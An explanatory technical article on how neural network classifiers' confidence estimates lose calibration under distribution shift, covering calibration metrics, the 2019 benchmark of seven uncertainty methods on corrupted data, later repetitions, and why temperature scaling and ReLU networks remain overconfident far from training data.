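# How neural network uncertainty estimates degrade under distribution shift

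## What calibration is and how distribution shift can break it

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by animal, X-rays by diagnosis, or exam questions by correct option. A neural network classifier usually outputs a probability for every class, and people use those probabilities to decide when to act on its answer and when to check it. A physician might accept a diagnosis at 98% and review one at 60%. This is sound only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. A network can be calibrated on data like its training data but not on data from a new hospital or a different camera. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and data from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution.

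### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence, in this case 0.67.

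The softmax formula doesn't measure how closely an input relates to the training data. It depends only on the gaps between logits, which can grow without limit. Many networks use units with piecewise linear outputs, which continue along a straight line beyond the training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites research that identifies these units as a core reason for overconfidence far from the training data. If the logits above grow fivefold, to 10, 5 and 0, as an input moves away from the training examples, confidence rises to 0.99 in a region with no training data. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketched this situation and warned that people often misread the softmax output as the model's certainty.

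A network is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. Most studies measure this version, called top-label calibration, which covers only the network's top answer. Full calibration is stricter and requires the whole list of probabilities to match the observed frequencies. The difference matters in medicine, for example, when the second most likely diagnosis is the dangerous one.

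### Measuring it

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N predictions into bins by confidence, compute the accuracy and the mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Suppose a network makes 200 predictions on clean data, 100 at confidence 0.9 and 100 at 0.6. It is right 80 times in the first group and 60 times in the second. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so ECE is 0.05. After the data shift, the network still makes 100 predictions at each confidence level, but only 50 and 45 of them are right. The gaps grow to 0.4 and 0.15, and ECE rises to 0.275. Mean confidence is 0.75 in both cases, so a user who sees only the network's outputs can't tell that anything changed.

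| | Clean data | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right at confidence 0.9 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Right at confidence 0.6 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Mean confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.475 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Brier score (two classes) | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 |

ECE depends heavily on the bins. Opposite errors inside one bin cancel. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes a bin where half the predictions are 0.35 and half are 0.65 while the true frequency is 0.5, so ECE is zero although every prediction is off by 0.15. Narrow bins can make ECE too high, because a bin with only a handful of predictions shows a gap by chance alone. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that this bias varies with a model's accuracy.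 In one family of image classifiers, the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

Dropping the bins does not help much. If two inputs are equally common, and the answer is always no for one and always yes for the other, a predictor that gives both a 0.5 chance of yes has an ECE of zero. Changing those predictions to 0.499 and 0.501, respectively, raises ECE to 0.499. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a similar pair of predictors to show how discontinuous the measure is. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that, without assumptions about the data, no estimator can reliably recover squared ECE from a finite sample.

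A deeper weakness of ECE is that it can be perfect for predictions that carry no information about individual cases. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't separate rainy days from dry ones. This ability to separate cases is called discrimination. For a classifier, it means having higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance. In the network example above, AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.53, so after the shift the network's confidence is both too high and nearly useless for picking out errors. Calibration can also change while discrimination stays the same, as when halving all of a well-calibrated classifier's confidences ruins its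 calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged.

Two other measures reward both properties at once. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

Some papers divide this by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable. Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, looks only at the probability of the true answer:

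NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

The Brier score and NLL are both proper scoring rules, meaning that on average no forecast scores better than the true probabilities. The constant rain forecast therefore scores worse than any calibrated forecast that distinguishes wet days from dry ones. However, both scores combine calibration and discrimination in a single number, which makes them harder to interpret. In the example, the Brier score rises by 0.27, with about 0.17 due to worse calibration and 0.10 to worse discrimination, but the score alone does not show this split. NLL is also very sensitive to extreme probabilities. It becomes infinite if even one true answer is assigned probability zero, which, as Lane points out, is a serious problem in datasets where some labels are wrong.

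### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. The standard laboratory case uses blurred or noisy versions of familiar photographs, which keep their original labels. A calibrated network can become miscalibrated under this kind of shift because calibration is an average over all the inputs that receive the same confidence, and changing the mix can change that average. For example, a network might assign a confidence of 0.8 to a group of street scenes, half of them by day, where it is right 95% of the time, and half by night, where it is right 65% of the time. Its accuracy on the group is 80%, which matches its confidence. If nine in ten scenes are now at night, its accuracy drops to 68% while its confidence stays at 0.8.

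In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as last year. A network whose probabilities reflect last year's frequencies will underestimate each patient's risk of having the disease.

The relation between input and answer can also change. For example, after interest rates rise, the same kind of applicants may repay their loans less often, and a model that predicts repayment cannot detect this change from its inputs.

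Finally, an input may belong to none of the network's classes. A handwritten-digit classifier that is given a letter must still assign the ten digits probabilities that sum to one. No digit is correct, so calibration in the strict sense does not apply, and researchers instead check whether the network's confidence falls on such inputs.

### How recalibration became standard

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017 Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an old design had an ECE of 4.85%. A much more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, nearly all of it from overconfidence.

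Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the training objective, which is to minimize NLL on the training examples. Once a large network classifies almost all of them correctly, it can lower NLL further only by becoming more confident, so training keeps raising its confidence. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on the test data rose, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse. ECE was higher in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalization (a technique that stabilizes training), or had weaker penalties on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these changes caused the higher ECE.

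They recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.51 instead of 0.67. Practitioners choose the T that minimizes NLL on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out data and raised ECE to 25.49%. Adjusting a finished model this way is called post-hoc recalibration, and it became routine. According to *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, temperature scaling is probably still the most widely used form, although some newer methods now beat it.

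Guo and colleagues explicitly assumed that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted on clean data contains no information about a later shift. For one satellite-image model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), such a temperature left ECE under cloud cover almost unchanged, at 0.403 against 0.400.

### Averaging over many networks

Temperature scaling rescales the output of one network. The main alternatives average over several, and the motive is a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself: a smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7 however many digits one has studied. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Near those data they mostly agree, and far away they may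 not. A single network hides that disagreement. Bayesian statistics brings it in by giving each weight setting w a posterior probability in light of the data D and averaging the predictions accordingly:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the Bayesian model average. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers approximate it.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates Bayesian inference with relatively little computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani left it on at prediction time, ran the same input through the network many times and averaged the results. They proved that this amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a related statistical model. In one of their demonstrations, networks extrapolated a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide far beyond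 its end. The ordinary network confidently predicted an absurd value. With dropout left on, the prediction was just as absurd but had a wide margin of uncertainty. One objection is that engineers often set the dropout rate by hand, so it isn't obvious that the spread of predictions depends on the data, as a real posterior must.

Variational inference approximates the posterior more directly. Each weight has a probability distribution, typically described by a mean and a spread, instead of a single value. Training fits these distributions to the data while a penalty keeps them close to a prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. The network makes a prediction by drawing several sets of weights and averaging the outputs. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) showed how to do this with the standard training algorithm for neural networks. Storing a mean and a spread for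 each weight doubles the number of parameters, and these simple distributions can approximate the true posterior poorly.

A deep ensemble doesn't require Bayesian methods. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights and averaged their probabilities. If one network gives class A a probability of 0.99 on an unfamiliar input and another gives class B 0.99, the average is close to 0.5 for each class, which is a far more sensible estimate than either. Training each network on its own random resample of the data made results worse, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Averaging doesn't help when all the networks extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

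Unlike temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. That gives some reason to expect these averaging methods to hold up better under shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the first large comparison, found that ensembles performed best on heavily corrupted images.

### Why no method can guarantee calibration under every shift

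Suppose a network trained on a two-class task is used only on kinds of input absent from its training data. In one scenario, the rule it learned carries over, and its answers are right 90% of the time. In a second scenario, the correct answers are reversed, so the same outputs are right 10% of the time. Without labels for the new inputs, the available data are identical in both scenarios, so any method must produce the same outputs in both. A confidence of 0.9 is perfect in the first scenario but 0.8 too high in the second, while a confidence of 0.5 is off by 0.4 in each. Any other value is off by more than 0.4 in one of them.

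A method can guess at random and report a confidence of 0.5, which is correct in both worlds but useless. The guarantee is impossible only for informative predictions.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general form of the argument in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone with complete knowledge of the training distribution and unlimited unlabeled inputs from the new one can't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data, unless some assumption about the shift determines how answers depend on inputs. Without the accuracy, they can't tell whether the classifier's mean confidence is too high.

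Garg and colleagues also give an example that reverses no answers and uses only the two most ordinary shifts, label shift and covariate shift. Inputs are numbers in two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, one per class. Suppose the clusters are equally common in training, but in use 90% of the inputs follow the first cluster's curve and 10% follow the second's. Under label shift, the first class has become more frequent, and an input halfway between the clusters belongs to it with probability 0.9. Under covariate shift, the relation from input to answer is unchanged, so that probability is still 0.5. Both explanations fit all the observed data, so no method can give the correct probability in both cases.

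The argument also applies to methods that return a set of plausible answers with a guaranteed coverage, such as a 90% chance of including the true one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved that without labels from the new data, no rule can guarantee such coverage for every class under every shift while keeping its sets as small as possible. Returning every label guarantees coverage but gives the user no information. For conformal prediction, a standard technique, a bound in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) subtracts up to twice the distance between the old and new distributions from the guaranteed coverage. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a 90% guarantee falls to about 70%, and at 0.45 it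 falls to zero.

Distribution shift can also break the calibration of Bayesian methods. Their predictions far from the training data depend on the prior, which is an assumption, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted that even exact Bayesian model averaging is not guaranteed to be robust to domain shift.

Accuracy on shifted data can be estimated under some assumptions about the shift, though not in general. If the shift is known to be pure covariate shift and the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones, reweighting the training examples by how much more or less common each kind of input has become gives a valid estimate. Under label shift, reweighting by the change in class frequencies works too. A modest number of labels from the new data also helps. Some methods do well on shifts that occur in practice despite having no guarantee. Garg and colleagues built one that predicts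 accuracy from unlabeled inputs two to four times more precisely than earlier methods across their benchmarks, but they point out that, by their own theorem, it must fail on other shifts. Any such success depends on an assumption about the shift, even if the assumption is unstated.

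## The 2019 benchmark of seven methods on corrupted data

Since no method can stay calibrated under every shift, only experiments can show which methods stay calibrated under the shifts that occur in practice. Ovadia and colleagues at Google Research and DeepMind compared seven methods on six datasets, and on most of the datasets they increased the shift in measured steps. They asked whether methods that are well calibrated on ordinary test data remain so on shifted data, how accuracy and uncertainty change together as the shift grows, and whether any method does well throughout.

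As the data grew more corrupted, no method's confidence fell as fast as its accuracy, so ECE did not stay flat for any of them. Deep ensembles came closest on most of the data, but variational inference did best on handwritten digits, and dropout did best on heavily scrambled advertising records.

### Methods and data

The baseline was a plain network with unadjusted softmax probabilities. Temperature scaling used a temperature fitted on clean validation data, and the deep ensembles averaged the predictions of ten networks. The benchmark also included Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference, each applied either to the full network or to only the last layer. The last-layer versions run most of the network once and repeat only the final step, so they need little more computation than a single prediction. An ensemble of ten needs ten times the computation and storage of one network.

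The team tuned the methods for log-likelihood on clean validation data, except on ImageNet. They used shifted data only for testing.

| Data | Task | Network | Shift | Inputs from outside the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | LeNet, a small convolutional network | Rotation by 15 to 180 degrees, or sideways movement by 2 to 14 pixels | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at 5 severities | Photographed house numbers |
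| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 50-layer ResNet | The same corruptions | None |
| 20 Newsgroups | Online posts, 10 of the 20 topics | LSTM, an older kind of text network | None | Posts on the other 10 topics, and unrelated text |
| Criteo | Whether a user clicks on an ad | Network with three hidden layers | 5% to 95% of categorical features randomized | None |
| Bacterial genomes | DNA sequences, 10 classes | Convolutional network | None | Sequences from 60 other classes |

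The Criteo dataset has 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one with a fixed probability. This roughly imitates how some categories disappear and new ones arrive in an advertising system.

### How the corruption benchmarks work

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. The types fall into four groups:

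- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each photograph. The severities range from hardly noticeable to levels that can nearly obliterate the object. CIFAR-10-C applies the same approach to CIFAR-10. Every image keeps its original label, so researchers can measure accuracy and calibration at each severity without new labels.

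Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on these corruptions and asked anyone who did to say so clearly. Fog and blur are no longer an unfamiliar shift for a network trained on them, so its score will overstate its robustness. For development, they supplied four extra corruption types, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and color saturation.

Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of corruption, including Gaussian blur, to make 80 corrupted versions of each test set. During training they altered the images only by flipping and cropping them, so the corruptions were new to the networks.

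### Results on corrupted photographs

In their appendix, Ovadia and colleagues report the median and 75th percentile of expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 75th percentile | ImageNet median | ImageNet 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
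| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Three of the methods, temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles, have a median ECE of 0.05 or less on corrupted CIFAR-10, with dropout slightly ahead of ensembles. Ensembles do better on the hardest corruptions, with an ECE of 0.110 at the 75th percentile, compared with about 0.18 for temperature scaling and dropout. Testing only mild corruptions would therefore show little benefit from using ten networks.

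On ImageNet the ensemble's advantage is larger. Its ECE is 0.053 at the 75th percentile, about a third of the plain network's and half of dropout's. Temperature scaling helps much less here than on CIFAR-10, lowering the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.072.

ECE does not measure discrimination, so the Brier score is a useful second check. On CIFAR-10 the median Brier score (lower is better) is 0.425 for the plain network, 0.392 with temperature scaling, 0.349 with dropout and 0.299 for ensembles. Ensembles are therefore clearly better overall, even though dropout has a lower median ECE, and they are also the most accurate on the corrupted images.

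On ImageNet, dropout cuts the median ECE from the plain network's 0.102 to 0.043 but raises the median Brier score from 0.733 to 0.754 (lower is better for both). Its probabilities match its accuracy more closely, but its predictions are less informative. That trade might suit someone who needs reliable probabilities, but not someone who mainly needs correct answers.

### Where the ranking changed

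On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier score under strong shift. It was the least confident method overall. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits by 60 degrees, its high-confidence predictions were right more often than those of any other method. Most of the other methods were highly confident even on images of letters.

That success did not carry over to larger problems. The team got variational inference to work on CIFAR-10 only by applying it to a single layer in each block of the network, removing batch normalization, changing the activation function and carefully tuning the starting values. The resulting network was better calibrated than the plain one but less well calibrated than dropout and ensembles on median ECE. The team did not report variational inference results for ImageNet and had difficulty getting the method to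 work with the LSTM.

It failed outright on Criteo, with a Brier score of 0.512 and an ECE of 0.254 at all three reported quartiles. A network would get roughly these scores by predicting "no click" with near certainty every time, because about a quarter of the examples are clicks.

Two of the three reviewers of the paper by Ovadia and colleagues asked why variational inference did so well on MNIST and not elsewhere. The published paper reports that variational inference was difficult to train but doesn't explain the MNIST result. Without an explanation, anyone choosing a method will find it hard to tell whether a new dataset will behave like MNIST or like CIFAR-10. The practical lesson is that rankings on MNIST don't predict rankings on other data.

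The last-layer methods were mostly disappointing. On CIFAR-10 their median ECE was slightly worse than the plain network's, and on newsgroup posts they gave more wrong answers with high confidence. This is probably because they treat everything before the last layer as certain. If the earlier layers turn a blurred truck into features typical of a ship, varying the last layer's weights will not reveal the mistake. On ImageNet, however, last-layer dropout had a lower ECE than the plain network (0.071 against 0.102) and a slightly better Brier score.

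The Criteo results differ most from those on photographs:

| Method | Median Brier | 75th percentile Brier | Median ECE | 75th percentile ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On Criteo, temperature scaling did worse than no recalibration on every measure. In a blog post about the study, team members Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado wrote that it "often made things worse on shifted data". The published quartiles support that only for Criteo. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, temperature scaling had lower ECE and Brier scores than the plain network at every quartile, though much of this benefit disappeared as the shift grew.

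Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of randomization, but dropout did better when more than about 60% of the categorical features were randomized. Ensembles had no advantage over the plain network in ECE. Most of the decline in Brier scores came from worse calibration, but the ensemble's ability to separate likely clicks from unlikely ones also declined faster than any other method's.

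Predicting the average click rate of 25% for every ad would give a Brier score of about 0.38 and an ECE near zero. Under heavy shift, at the 75th percentile, every method in the study scored worse than this constant prediction, including dropout, which had a Brier score of 0.393.

### Inputs from outside the known classes

For inputs that belong to none of the classes, the benchmark measured confidence and entropy, which is how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has an entropy of zero. Higher entropy on unfamiliar inputs is useful because a system can then set those inputs aside for a person to check.

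On the newsgroup posts, only ensembles had consistently higher entropy for the ten unfamiliar topics than for the familiar ones. Most methods handled completely unrelated text better, presumably because it differs more from the training posts. Temperature scaling did little to raise uncertainty on the unfamiliar topics, but it produced the highest entropy of all the methods for CIFAR-10 networks given photographs of house numbers.

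The genome test is closer to a practical problem, because a system that identifies bacteria from DNA will sometimes receive a sequence from a species missing from its training data. The networks correctly classified about 80% of sequences from the ten known classes. Ovadia and colleagues then mixed in sequences from 60 unknown classes and kept only the predictions with confidence of at least 0.9. Fewer than 65% of those predictions were correct, even for ensembles, the best method.

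An unknown bacterium always counts as an error in this test, so the figure depends on how many unknown bacteria the test data contains. A calibrated system would still have been right at least 90% of the time on the predictions it kept. The ensemble assigned high confidence to far too many sequences for which it had no correct label.

### Ensemble size and network capacity

Training and running ten networks takes a lot of compute, so the team tested ensembles of different sizes. Performance kept improving up to 50 networks, but five networks provided most of the gain. Dropout and variational inference likewise improved little after about five sampled predictions. Extra samples made almost no difference for the last-layer methods.

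An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as a single network, and one reviewer of the paper by Ovadia and colleagues asked whether that alone explained its success. In the published paper, the team tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each convolutional layer) in the plain and dropout networks. At medium and high severities, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

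This is evidence against the idea that any extra capacity would help as much as an ensemble, but it isn't conclusive. Doubling the filters throughout a network gives it about four times as many weights, while the ensemble has ten times as many. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a sufficiently large single network can match an ensemble of smaller ones, including on shifted data. It is safe to conclude from the 2019 result that an ensemble beats one of its own members and that modest widening does not close the gap.

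### What the study left open

Most of the shifts in the benchmark were artificial. Adding the same kind of noise to every image is easy to control, but a new hospital or camera changes many things at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) warns that findings on synthetic corruptions may not hold for realistic shifts. In the paper's own tests on eight tasks with real shifts, ensembles were still among the most effective methods.

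Large rotations of MNIST digits also change the relation between image and label. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6, so the benchmark counts a network that confidently classifies it as a 9 as overconfident, even though that prediction is reasonable. Part of variational inference's advantage on heavily rotated digits may come from having low confidence on images that can no longer be reliably matched to their labels.

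The study by Ovadia and colleagues tested only classification, not regression or text generation. It left out methods that model the inputs and methods that use a separate detector for unfamiliar data, because they rest on different assumptions and are hard to compare fairly. Its Bayesian methods were all rough approximations. One reviewer expected that exact Bayesian inference would not degrade under shift and blamed the approximations for the failures, but the benchmark could not test this.

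Finally, the networks were already fairly old designs in 2019, and image models have changed a great deal since.

### Repetitions in 2026

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 part of the benchmark in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), with an 18-layer ResNet and using ensembles of four and five random seeds. They compared clean images with images at the highest corruption severity, and report that their results closely match those of the 2019 study for the three methods both tested.

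| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severity 5 | ECE, clean | ECE, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.941 | 0.558 | 0.034 | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.936 | 0.578 | 0.021 | 0.251 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.032 | 0.308 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 0.575 | 0.007 | 0.206 |

The deep ensemble is again the best calibrated, but its calibration still gets much worse under corruption. Its ECE is about a fifth of the single network's on clean images and about two thirds of it at severity 5. If the whole gap at severity 5 is overconfidence, the ensemble's mean confidence was about 78% with an accuracy of 57.5%, and the single network's was about 88% with an accuracy of 56%. The ensemble lowered its confidence more than the single network did, but not nearly enough to match its accuracy.

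BatchEnsemble is designed to get the same benefit with fewer parameters. Its members share one set of weights, which each member rescales with its own small set of numbers. Four members need 11.2 million parameters, compared with 44.7 million for four separate networks. But its ECE of 0.308 is close to the single network's, and its accuracy is slightly lower.

Zamyatin and colleagues traced this to a lack of disagreement among BatchEnsemble's members. On the corrupted images, a standard measure of how much members' predictions differ was 0.176 for the deep ensemble and 0.008 for BatchEnsemble. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and gave almost identical answers, so averaging them changed little. The original BatchEnsemble paper had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, a setting Zamyatin and colleagues did not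 test.

Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, report ECE at every severity on CIFAR-100-C, the version with 100 classes. For an ensemble of four 50-layer ResNets, ECE rises from 6.4% at severity 1 to 9.1%, 12.3%, 16.4% and then 22.1% at severity 5. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports the same steady rise on CIFAR-100-C for every recalibration method it covers.

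Şuteu and Şerban got a much more encouraging result with transformers, a newer type of network, pretrained on a larger image collection. On ImageNet-C, a single transformer's ECE rose from 4.2% to 9.6% as severity increased. An ensemble of four stayed below 2% throughout, so its confidence closely tracked its accuracy even as accuracy fell from 76% to 44%.

The same kind of ensemble became much less calibrated on CIFAR-100-C, where its ECE rose from 5.4% to 17.1%. It was more accurate there than on ImageNet-C at every severity, so it was better calibrated on the harder task. Combining a newer architecture with an ensemble can nearly eliminate the loss of calibration on one corruption benchmark but leave most of it on another.

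## Temperature scaling and other recalibration fitted before the shift

Temperature scaling improved calibration on the 2019 benchmark's corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but the benefit shrank as the corruption grew. The temperature fitted on clean data stays the same when a shift changes how overconfident the network is.

### How a fitted temperature goes out of date

In a task with two classes, confidence depends only on the margin m, the gap between the two logits, and on the temperature T:

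confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

Suppose, for simplicity, that the margin is 3 on every clean input, so raw confidence is 0.95. If the network is right only 88% of the time, a temperature of about 1.5 brings confidence down to 0.88.

After the shift, the margin falls to 2 and accuracy to 65%. With the old temperature, confidence is 79%, 14 points too high. The right temperature would be about 3.2, but it can't be estimated from the clean data.

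| | Clean data | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Raw confidence | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Confidence at T = 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Correct temperature | 1.5 | 3.2 |

The old temperature would still have been right if the margin had fallen to about 0.93. A temperature fitted before a shift therefore stays correct only if margins shrink enough to match the drop in accuracy, and they usually shrink too little.

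In this example, the temperature fitted before the shift is still better than none, since raw confidence after the shift is 0.88. But an old temperature can also make calibration worse. Suppose the margins were half as large, 1.5 before the shift and 1 after it, with the same accuracies. Raw confidence on clean data would be 0.82. This is too low, so fitting would give a temperature of 0.75, which raises it. After the shift, raw confidence would be 0.73 and rescaled confidence 0.79, which is further from the accuracy of 65%. Some recent image models appear to behave this way.

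### Near-certainty far from the training data

Margins can even grow as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that margins almost always grow in ReLU networks, a very common kind, if the inputs move far enough. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

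The proof follows an input along a straight line away from the origin. Because there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two logits change at the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit, and the confidence of the leading class tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided no region gives two classes identical linear coefficients. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating that condition.

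With a fixed temperature, confidence still approaches 1 as distance grows, only more slowly. If the margin starts at zero and grows by 1 for each unit of distance, confidence reaches 0.99 at a distance of 4.6 without scaling, at 6.9 with a temperature of 1.5, and at 46 with a temperature of 10. Confidence would stay constant only if the temperature grew in proportion to the distance.

More elaborate adjustments of the same logits have the same problem. A margin of 10 may come from an easy, familiar image or from an input far outside the training data, and a rule that uses only the logits must treat the two alike. Hein and colleagues concluded that processing the softmax scores after training isn't enough and that the network or its training has to change.

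The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. On corruption benchmarks, confidence usually does fall, but too slowly. The theorem does show that a standard network has no built-in mechanism that lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

Hein and colleagues' remedy was to train on noise images as well. Half of each training batch was noise, and the objective pushed the network toward equal probabilities for all classes on those images. Because the network stayed confident on slightly different noise, they also searched around each noise image for the variant that made the network most confident and trained on that. Confidence fell on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

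### Building distance into the network

Some models give low-confidence predictions far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fall toward zero with distance. Far from all the examples, the logits are therefore nearly equal, and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved a bound on the distance at which this is guaranteed, and called getting the same guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

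One attempt is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). One of its two changes to a standard network is to make the output layer an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance as well as a mean. The variance is small near the training examples and larger away from them. With two classes, a common approximation divides the margin by √(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² is the margin's variance. A margin of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 when the variance is zero and 0.79 when it is 10.

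The other change is in the hidden layers. An ordinary classifier may map a strange image to almost the same internal features as a familiar one, so an output layer that measures distance between features would measure almost no distance between the two. Spectral normalization caps how much each hidden layer can stretch its input. In networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, a tight enough cap also prevents the network from mapping different inputs to nearly the same features.

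The extended paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that distance from the training data deserves as much weight as distance from the decision boundary, which ordinary softmax confidence reflects. SNGP's probabilities combine the two. A prediction takes one pass through the network, so it needs far less compute than dropout or an ensemble. However, the network must be trained this way from the start, and the method works only if distance between features tracks the differences that cause errors.

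### Fitting the calibrator on other data

Many users can't retrain their network, but they can change the data on which they fit the temperature. Each such change relies on a guess about the coming shift.

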